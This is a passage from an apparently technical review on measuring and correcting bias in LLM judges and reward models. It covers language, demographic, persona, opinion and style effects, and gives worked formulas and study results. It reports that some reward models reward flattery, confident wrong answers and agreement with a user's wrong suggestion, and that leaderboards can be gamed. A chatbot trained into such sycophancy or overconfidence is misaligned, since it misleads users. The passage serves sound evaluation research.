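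More recent models make fewer ranking errors. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open language model prompted as a judge, ranked 86.6% of pairs correctly across 23 languages and 88.8% in English. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5% outside English. These gains don't show that scores are now comparable between languages, because a model can score both responses in a pair too high or too low by the same amount and still rank them correctly.

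### Do judges give consistent verdicts?

Another way to test LLM judges is to give them the same answer in different languages and see whether the verdict changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) did this with five judges, 25 languages and five tasks. It measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when verdicts agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was about 0.3. Consistency with English was generally higher for European languages than for languages with little training data.

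All the answers in this study were reference answers, which are supposed to be correct. When a judge accepts almost everything, kappa can be low even though its verdicts rarely change:

agreement = chance agreement + kappa × (1 − chance agreement)

On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers. Its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.14 because chance agreement was 95.4%. GPT-4o accepted 65.6% of summaries and had a higher kappa of 0.54, though its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time. An auditor should therefore report both kappa and the share of verdicts that change between languages.

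Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades helped, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on one task. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote among three open models. The vote was usually more consistent than the least consistent of the three, but beat the most consistent in only two of ten comparisons.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, because a judge can make the same mistake in every language. Detecting this requires human ratings or known answers in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges in a large archive of language research. Only 33 used them for evaluation in multilingual settings or in languages with little data. The survey found that these papers often relied on a single judge and trusted its verdicts too much.

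### Comparing answers in different languages

A judge that is lenient when scoring one language at a time may behave differently when two appear together. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges' accuracy was close to chance. The gaps were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects like psychology and business.

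In a second test, one answer was in English and the other was in another language. The researchers measured the preference for English as follows:

preference = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

For example, a judge that is 90% accurate when the English answer is correct and 70% accurate when it is wrong has a 20-point preference for English. It picks the English answer 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, or 60% overall. With English questions, most judges preferred English answers, even though their instructions were to ignore the language. With questions in the other language, some judges still preferred English, while others preferred the language of the question. An answer in the language of the question is usually more helpful to a real user, so preferring it isn't necessarily a fault.

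Perplexity, another measure of how surprising a text is to a model, explained only part of the bias. Judges tended to prefer the less surprising answer, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity. Language still helped predict preferences after the researchers accounted for perplexity, especially for Yoruba. As with NLL, imperfect measurement of perplexity could explain some of this remaining effect.

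The preference for English seems to contradict the higher scores that weak responses received in other languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with less data. Differences in format may explain part of the disagreement. A judge that scores one text at a time can apply a different standard in each language, but a judge that compares two texts may apply the same standard to both. Answer quality may also matter. Fu and Liu's study, one of those cited, scored only reference answers. If evaluators compress scores toward the middle in unfamiliar languages, strong answers would lose points and weak ones would gain them. No study here scores both strong and weak answers in both formats, which would test these explanations.

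The clearest test for a language preference compares the same answer in two languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four LLM judges on good English answers paired with their Chinese translations. A fair judge should rate each pair a tie, and the judges did so in 82% to 97.5% of comparisons. In the rest, they chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose Chinese 15.0% of the time and English 2.6%. The judges therefore showed no simple preference for English, though any improvements made in translation might have favoured Chinese.

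Yin's main experiment used 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instructions better than the other. GPT-4.1 mini, told to preserve every error, translated them into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of judgments changed when the language changed, and every judge was most accurate in English.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Judgments that changed |
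|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |

Accuracy here counts a tie as half correct. When ties count as wrong, the figures for GPT-4.1 Mini imply that about 10% of its judgments changed from correct to incorrect and about 4% from incorrect to correct. This imbalance is evidence that accuracy really is lower in Chinese. Yin found a significant imbalance for every judge.

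The total number of changes is harder to interpret, because judges are inconsistent even in English. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's English judgments and 9.3% of DeepSeek's, about as many as changing the language did. Rewording the English pairs would show how many judgments change when the language stays the same.

### Do question parameters carry over?

Item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, describes each test question by parameters such as its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, published in November 2026, tested whether these parameters stay the same when the questions are translated. It used the answers of about 100 language models to school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven.

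The fullest version of the model gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is the question's discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones), and c is the chance that a very weak model answers the question correctly. The study fitted this statistical model separately in each language and compared the results.

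| Parameter | Average rank correlation between languages, mathematics |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.47 |
| Guessing | 0.35 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 |

Noise alone doesn't explain the low figure for discrimination. When the researchers split the language models into two halves and estimated discrimination from each half in the same language, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.62. Discrimination plays the same role as the slope in measurement invariance, so English slopes would be a poor basis for comparing scores in another language. If the criteria in a translated grading rubric behave like these questions, an auditor should re-estimate their slopes in each language.

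The paper doesn't use classical differential item functioning (DIF) analysis because that method compares groups with equal ability. The same language models take the test in every language, but their overall performance depends on the language. A model that solves a problem in English may fail in Swahili because it reads Swahili poorly, so its English ability is not a suitable match for its Swahili ability. The researchers mainly compared the order of the parameters instead.

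They also ran a DIF test that doesn't assume equal ability. They chose as anchors the 63 mathematics problems whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, and used them to put the English and translated difficulties on one scale. They then tested whether each remaining problem had become harder or easier relative to the anchors. The average shift was 1.14 log-odds, enough to lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 24%. Of the general-knowledge questions, 32% showed DIF on average, rising to 69% in Swahili.

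This test can't detect a change that makes every question harder by the same amount, because the anchor questions get harder too and the change is counted as lower ability. It also uses a version of the model without a discrimination parameter, so differences in slope may appear as differences in difficulty.

Auditors can use parallel translations to measure a shift in a reward model's scores that affects every response in a language, just as they use matched pairs for dialects. This works only if the translations preserve the quality of the responses.

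## User personas and demographic labels

Rewriting a response in another dialect or language may change its quality. To avoid this, an auditor can keep the response the same and change only the description of the person who asked for it or wrote it. If the description is irrelevant to the request, the response is equally good with either description, so an average difference in score comes from how the reward model measures quality. Most of the evidence below comes from trained reward models' scores on such pairs.

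The design has two weaknesses. When the description is in the prompt, the shift includes any prompt constant. The description may also be relevant to the request, in which case the same response really is better for one user than for another.

### Labels on the response

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a short demographic label, such as "I am a woman.", to the start of the response. They called the resulting change in a reward model's preferences "prefix bias". The two texts they compare answer the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

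Their measure of auto-influence puts two different prefixes, p₁ and p₂, on copies of the same response:

auto-influence = |share of responses for which the p₁ copy wins − 0.5|

It is 0 for an unbiased reward model and at most 0.5. Cross-influence puts the prefixes on two responses of different quality:

cross-influence = |accuracy with p₁ on the better response and p₂ on the worse one − accuracy with no prefixes|

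An auditor needs both because a win rate doesn't measure how much the scores differ. A reward model that always gave the "woman" copy an extra 0.01 points would have the highest possible auto-influence, but it would almost never rank a worse response above a better one.

Kumar and colleagues trained their own reward models. For their main example, they trained Llama 2 7B on comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, using upvotes as a proxy for human preferences. The model ranked 79% of pairs correctly without prefixes.

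| Favored prefix | Compared with | Wins on identical responses | Change in accuracy with the favored prefix on the worse response (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | None | 98.8% | −18.0 |
| Woman | Man | 90.5% | −9.2 |
| Man | None | 93.0% | −3.7 |
| Black | None | 99.4% | −15.2 |
| Black | White | 79.4% | −10.2 |
| Black | Hispanic | 81.9% | −1.9 |

"Black" outscored "Hispanic" slightly more often than it outscored "white", but pairing it with "Hispanic" reversed far fewer rankings. When both responses had the same prefix, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of its original level, so the prefix seems to have raised scores without making the reward model worse at telling good responses from bad ones. On another Reddit forum, putting "man" on the better response and "woman" on the worse one cut accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

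Comparisons against prompts with no prefix don't isolate race or gender, because any self-introduction might raise the score. Adding a neutral sentence such as "I am left-handed" would show how much of the effect comes from the introduction alone.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on four Reddit forums preferred "woman" to "man" and usually preferred "black" to "Hispanic" and "Hispanic" to "white", with no prefix last. Those trained on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of chatbot responses, generally preferred no prefix and tended to prefer "white" to "black". A chatbot's claim to be a woman is false, so a lower score for any such prefix may be correct there, but that would not justify penalizing one race more than another.

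Before this training, the underlying language models preferred different prefixes. After training on the Reddit data, their preferences were similar, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that most of the bias came from the preference data. But these reward models read both responses in a single text, so the results may not apply to reward models that score each response separately.

Their remedy is data augmentation. They added three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen prefixes and the original human preference. Because the prefixes in these copies are unrelated to which response people preferred, relying on them increases the training loss. The method greatly reduced cross-influence, brought the preference between "woman" and "man" close to zero, and reduced accuracy only slightly. Training on race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training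 on gender prefixes did. The new reward models still usually preferred a response with no prefix, but even a tiny penalty can decide between otherwise identical texts.

### The user's state of mind

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes users by their psychological state instead. It sorts 5,001 Reddit posts into six profiles, such as Distressed-Vulnerable and Driven-Assertive. Nearly 95% of the 1,667 authors appeared in more than one profile across their three posts, so a reward model that reacts to these profiles could score the same answer differently for the same person on different days.

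GPT-4o then answered 127 questions without seeing any profile. Three reward models scored each answer seven times, once with each of the six profiles and once with no profile. The table gives effect sizes relative to the scores with no profile.

| Profile | Skywork | DeBERTa | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven-Assertive | −1.02 | −1.11 | +0.31 |
| Supportive-Conventional | −1.02 | −0.90 | +0.58 |
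| Risk-Seeking-Detached | −1.12 | −1.16 | +0.61 |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | −1.07 | −0.89 | +0.71 |
| Distressed-Vulnerable | −1.12 | −1.08 | +0.76 |
| Self-Actualized | −1.09 | −0.91 | +0.77 |

All six effects were larger than 1.0 for Skywork, as were three for DeBERTa. ArmoRM's effects were smaller and in the opposite direction. Harry and colleagues emphasise the distressed user, whom ArmoRM seems to favour and Skywork seems to penalise.

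However, Skywork's six effects differ by only 0.10, so its scores depended far more on the presence of a profile than on distress. Each profile was a long card listing personality scores, values, motives and attitudes to risk, and the baseline had no card. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models tend to give lower scores when prompts are longer, which could explain part of the penalty. An equally long card for an average user would make a better baseline. ArmoRM's effects vary more between profiles, so its scores may depend on the user's state as well as on the presence of a card.

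Harry and colleagues argue that a chatbot trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise distressed users and one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them. Scoring one answer per question can't establish this, because a shift in score common to all answers would cancel out in GRPO. The shift would still change how many conversations with distressed users a filter based on these scores keeps.

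Part of the shift may also be justified. The researchers wrote 50 of the questions as dilemmas whose right answer would depend on the user, such as whether to confront a friend about bad behavior. The seven conditions explained 22% to 60% of the variation in scores on these dilemmas, compared with 3% to 23% on the other 77 questions, which came from opinion surveys. An answer that ignores the user's profile may deserve a lower score whatever the profile is.

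### When the user should matter

Many fairness tests count any dependence on the user's group as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by ignoring group differences. But some questions require distinguishing between groups. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not women, and a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jewish candidates.

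Wang and colleagues therefore wrote some questions that call for different treatment and others that call for equal treatment. They also separated descriptive questions, which facts can settle, from normative ones, whose answers depend on values that the test's designers should state.

Demir and colleagues made the same separation before testing a reward model. They sorted their 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes.

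| Class | Pairs | Correct behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic information | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

An audit would count good personalization as bias if it pooled invariant pairs, where the prompt should not change the quality of the response, with dependent pairs, where it should. For example, a list of female directors should score well when the user asks for women and badly when the user asks for men. Suppose a reward model gives responses a bonus under the prompt they were written for, averaging 0.1 in the invariant pairs and 3 in the dependent pairs. If about 18% of the pairs are dependent, the pooled average is 0.62, about six times the unwarranted bonus of 0.1. Psychometricians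 would call the score difference in the dependent pairs impact, because the quality of the response really changes with the prompt.

Other tests require a reward model's scores to depend on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks whether a reward model picks the response that suits a particular user's context. A model that ignored the user would do badly on it, even though it would pass every test of invariance to the user.

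Sorting the pairs involves judgment. Demir and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, apply a policy developed with domain experts. The model treats positively framed requests as invariant by default, and it has to cite the specific content that should differ to label a pair dependent. Mistakes are therefore likely to put too many pairs in the invariant class, and an audit would then treat warranted differences in those pairs as bias.

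The labelling model may also tend to treat groups alike. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that language models often recognise relevant group differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. Splitting the task into two steps improved results across ten models and four benchmarks. An auditor using a language model to sort prompts could do the same.

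### Identical responses under paired prompts

Demir and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored identical responses higher when they were paired with white and male prompts. The table breaks down this preference by the prompt each response was written for.

| Comparison | Average shift | Share of responses scoring higher | Shift for responses written under white or male prompts | Shift for responses written under black or female prompts |
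|---|---|---|---|---|
| White over black | 0.24 | 69% | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Male over female | 0.24 | 74% | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The last two columns differ because a response gets a bonus under the prompt it was written for, and the bonus is larger for gender. Suppose a response written for a man and one written for a woman score the same under the female prompt. Under the male prompt, the one written for the man would score 0.29 higher on average, which gives it a 57% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. GRPO would pass this preference on to the chatbot.

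The researchers left out responses containing words such as "she" or "black", so explicit references can't explain the bonus. They had also trained the chatbot beforehand on 10,000 conversations that mention no people. The reward model must be reacting to subtler differences in content or tone.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* objects that real users rarely state their race or gender, and that people from different groups may ask different questions. It used scientific abstracts from eight academic fields and treated the fields as occupational groups. This removes the need for labels, but the prompt and response now change along with the group, so the comparison loses the main advantage of a fixed response.

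### Training a chatbot with paired prompts

Demir and colleagues tested four additions to GRPO, each of which links training on a prompt x to training on its counterpart x′.

**Response Matching** penalises the chatbot when its next-token probabilities differ between the two prompts. This also discourages harmless differences, such as a change of pronoun.

**Reward Symmetrization** scores each response under both prompts and uses the average:

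½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Here τ is a set of rules that swaps words such as "she" and "he" in the response. A response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it ranks above a response that scores 5 under both.

**Reward Expectation Matching** compares the average reward for responses to x, written μ, with the average for responses to x′, written μ′. It adds the penalty

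½ (μ − μ′)²

If responses to x have the higher average, the penalty gives slightly less credit to the best of them and slightly more to the best responses to x′. But the two averages come from different prompts, so their difference includes the prompt constants. Suppose the chatbot gives men and women the same answers and Skywork adds 0.24 under the male prompt. The penalty would treat the 0.24 difference as unequal quality and push the chatbot to give men worse answers and women better ones.

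**Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** avoids this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt:

gap under x = average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′))

The constant for x appears in both averages and cancels. The method calculates a second gap under x′ and penalises the squares of both. If the chatbot gives men and women the same answers, both gaps are zero. The word swap doesn't change names or implicit cues, and it may alter references to someone other than the user.

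The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter chatbot for 1,000 steps with each method and with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO raised the responses' helpfulness scores from Skywork, but it ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. DiscrimEval tests yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differ only in their demographics.

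Three LLM judges rated open-ended responses on four points: whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the response avoided unrequested comments about demographics. Ordinary GRPO lowered all four ratings. The transformed method had the highest overall rating, and all methods ended with similar Skywork scores on prompts that mention no people.

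Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended responses. A chatbot trained this way gave a fairly ordinary job description when asked about the role of a male change management executive, but described a job centred on gender inclusion when the executive was female. BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social stereotypes, showed little difference between the methods and made ordinary GRPO look unbiased.

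All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The evidence that they preserved quality is limited because the quality scores came from the same reward model that trained the chatbots. The judges rated one response at a time and had to imagine how the other group would have been treated. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on the invariant pairs, partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale. Averaging over many responses reduces random errors but not a bias that the judges share.

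Demir and colleagues then trained on a mixture of prompts and applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed method only to the invariant pairs. Ratings of responses to the dependent pairs stayed close to their starting level, whereas under ordinary GRPO they fell. But the DiscrimEval gap grew as much as under ordinary GRPO, and the chatbot trained with the transformed method answered fewer questions correctly when different treatment was right. It may have learned to make too few distinctions.

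### Constraining the reward model

These methods leave the reward model as it is. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, change its training instead. They distinguish sensitive attributes, which should not affect the result, from unrestricted ones, which may. In a teaching chatbot, for instance, gender would be sensitive and age unrestricted. Their method, FARO, minimises

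Bradley-Terry loss + λ × unfairness

and adjusts the weight λ during training. Unfairness is the difference between groups in the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. One version compares whole groups, another compares them separately for correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, and a third compares people with the same unrestricted attribute, such as the same age.

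The correct answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that there isn't enough information. On these questions, the bias score of the small model Gemma 2 2B fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the version, while accuracy changed by at most about a point. These results were compared with the original language model, so some of the improvement could come from the preference data rather than the fairness constraint. Comparing FARO with a reward model trained on the same data without the constraint would separate the two effects.

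FARO's probabilities depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore satisfy all three versions and still add 0.24 points to the score of every response for male users. That would matter if the scores were used to filter responses.

### Whose opinions reward models favor

A reward model can also favor a group by preferring the opinions its members hold. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with seven reward models and American survey questions answered by people from 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores to probabilities:

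P(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / sum of exp(r) over all answers

Alignment measures how closely these probabilities match the share of a group's members who chose each answer. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible difference.

The level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups by alignment was more consistent across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. Alignment was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and lower with people at the political extremes.

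The spread of a reward model's scores affects these results. Suppose a group splits 50%, 30% and 20% between three ordered answers. A reward model that scores them 2, 1 and 0 has an alignment of 0.86, while one that scores them 1, 0.5 and 0 has an alignment of 0.99, although both rank the answers in the same order. If many of the reward models gave nearly equal scores to all answers, they would align best with the most divided groups, which could produce a similar order of groups in every model. Measuring how closely each group's answers match an even split would test this explanation.

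Matching a group's opinions is different from measuring equally across groups. A reward model might score "yes" one point higher than "no" on a tax question for every user. Its scores don't depend on who the user is, but they match the opinions of groups that mostly answer yes more closely. Another reward model might score "yes" higher when the prompt describes the user as a Democrat and "no" higher when it describes a Republican. Its scores match both parties' opinions, but they depend on the user's label.

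These survey questions also have no correct answer, so an auditor can't match the responses on quality. To turn the questions into a test of invariance, the auditor could treat opinion as the group variable, write equally accurate and well-argued responses for each side, and compare their scores.

Elle also added demographic descriptions to the prompts to test whether the reward models would move towards the described group's opinions. The effects were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and alignment was usually better without the descriptions. One of the models that responded little was built on DeBERTa, and so was one whose scores fell sharply when Harry and colleagues added a profile. Both results could occur if a description lowers every answer's score by a similar amount, because such a shift cancels out in Elle's probabilities.

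## Writing style and subject matter

Writing style often changes how good an answer is, while a user's race or gender rarely does. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer explanation may contain details the reader needs, so an auditor can't assume that two responses with the same facts are equally good. To address this, researchers have asked people which version they prefer or used questions with known answers. Most of their experiments test trained reward models, but the regression methods below come from chatbot rankings based on LLM judges or human votes.

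### Reward models compared with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied five features of chatbot responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made 100 pairs of responses for each feature with the double-rewrite method from RATE, so a language model had rewritten both texts in each pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers tested four reward models and three LLM judges.

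Overall, the reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People preferred lists about as often as the models did, so the high figure for lists is not by itself evidence of bias. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

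Disagreement on individual pairs is not the same as a bias towards a feature. If a model prefers the feature in a share p of pairs, people prefer it in a share q, and their choices are unrelated, then

expected disagreement = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Comparing p with q is a better test for a consistent bias than measuring how often the model and people disagree. When p and q are both 50%, the model and people disagree on half of the pairs even though neither favours the feature more than the other. The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, although they chose flattery slightly less often than people did. With 100 pairs, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small gaps between p and q could be due to chance.

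Part of the pattern comes from the training data. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such tendencies. In the test pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at 0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

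Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though disagreement did not fall for every feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
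| Lists | +4.7 |

The reward models had not favoured lists and flattery more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected and disagreement rose for these features.

### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used correct answers in place of human votes. They had five reward models score a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a verbose right answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise right answers 171 and the verbose right answers 477.

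A reward model without a length bias should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or verbose. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but usually preferred it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias, preferring the wrong answer more often when the right one was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, which may have overcorrected it. A padded solution may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer.

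To test how reward models score expressions of uncertainty, the researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Reinforcement learning with such a model could teach a chatbot to sound certain when it is wrong.

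The third experiment added a suggested answer to the user's message. It used only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest when there was no suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
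| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A prompt constant can't explain these results, because the suggestion changes which answer the reward model prefers.

Reward models may also favour the style of particular chatbots. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of that model's writing, relative to the others. Each reward model's scores correlated with some of these measures, positively or negatively, with a strength between 0.2 and 0.4.

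### Formatting that gives away the answer

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed RewardBench texts in 28 ways that should not alter which response is better. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the better response always put its final answer in a box, and the worse one always put it under the heading "Answer". One change swapped the two formats and cut accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%, so reward models had partly relied on the format.

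After the swap, format is still correlated with correctness, but in the opposite direction. An auditor could separate their effects by scoring the right and wrong answers in each pair both with a box and with a heading. The average score difference between box and heading would measure the effect of format, and a larger difference for right answers than for wrong ones would indicate non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF).

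Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and its paraphrase ỹ. With s for the human rating, it minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

On difficult chat pairs, the 28 changes lowered accuracy by an average of 16.6 percentage points for an ordinary reward model and 8.7 points for the new model. The new model was less accurate than the ordinary one on the original pairs (66.4% against 70.6%) but more accurate on the changed pairs (57.7% against 54.1%). The method assumes that a paraphrase is as good as the original, so a careless paraphrase would train the model to ignore a real loss of quality.

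### How closely verbosity ratings follow length

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 language models. Three LLM judges rated the answers for verbosity, defined as unrequested additions such as disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help, and 151 people rated 300 of them. When ratings were averaged for each language model, the correlation with word count was 0.87 for the LLM judges and 0.44 for the people.

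This suggests that LLM judges rely more on length than people do, but noise could account for much of the gap. The human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits their correlation with any other measure to about √0.31 = 0.56. Correcting the human figure for this noise gives 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79, close to the judges' figure. The result also concerns ratings of verbosity rather than quality, and a judge could notice that an answer is long without giving it a better grade.

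### Adjusting rankings by regression

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to a baseline chatbot's on 805 instructions. The ranking was easy to manipulate. The baseline chatbot's own win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if both chatbots' answers were the same length.

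Their method has three steps.

1. Collect the judge's preferences and the lengths of both answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression in which chatbot m competes with baseline b on instruction x:

   log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

3. Set the length term to zero, predict the result for every instruction, and average the predictions.

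Here θ is a chatbot's general strength, and φ is the effect of length. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one chatbot than for the other. The tanh function flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little.

Suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 0.6, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.06, which gives the chatbot a 51% chance of winning. Without the length term as well, the chance is 40%.

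After the adjustment, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when researchers changed the requested length. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some sensitivity to length remained. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one chatbot's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested answer length.

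Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression on human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) includes answer length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. For each feature, it uses

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ_1 · z_1 + … + γ_4 · z_4

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference relative to the answers' combined length. A 20-word gap therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 words, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words. LMSYS then standardises each z so that the coefficients can be compared.

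The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, a response that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of beating an equally strong rival. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

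These equations have the same form as logistic-regression DIF, which predicts a pass from quality and group.

| | DIF test | Style-controlled ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Response passes or fails | Chatbot wins or loses |
| Quality | Measured for each response | Estimated strength of each chatbot |
| Group variable | Dialect, for example | Difference in length or formatting |
| Group coefficient | Reported as bias | Estimated, then removed |

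The main difference is that a DIF test needs a quality measure for each response, while these rankings estimate each chatbot's overall strength from the same votes they use to estimate the effect of style. If a chatbot's longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient will include some of that quality. The equations also lack a product term for quality and style, so they can't detect a length bias that affects only weak answers.

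Dubois and colleagues show that the adjustment can go badly wrong. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted one was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. An alternative that averages win rates separately for longer and shorter answers, much like the quality levels in a Mantel-Haenszel test, was even easier to exploit, with the same truncation raising its win rate by 40.8 percentage points.

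### Calibrating reward scores after training

Developers can also correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = true reward + b(length of y)

1. Score a large set of responses and record their lengths.
2. At each length, estimate the average score by fitting a line to responses of similar length, with the closest lengths counting most.
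3. Subtract this average from each response's score.

Suppose a long response scores 3.0 and a short one 2.5, and the average scores at their lengths are 2.2 and 1.2. After calibration they score 0.8 and 1.3, so the short response wins.

Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining calibration with a fixed penalty per character raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points. The same method works for other features that a program can count, and calibrating for headers, lists and bold text raised scores by 1.86 points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

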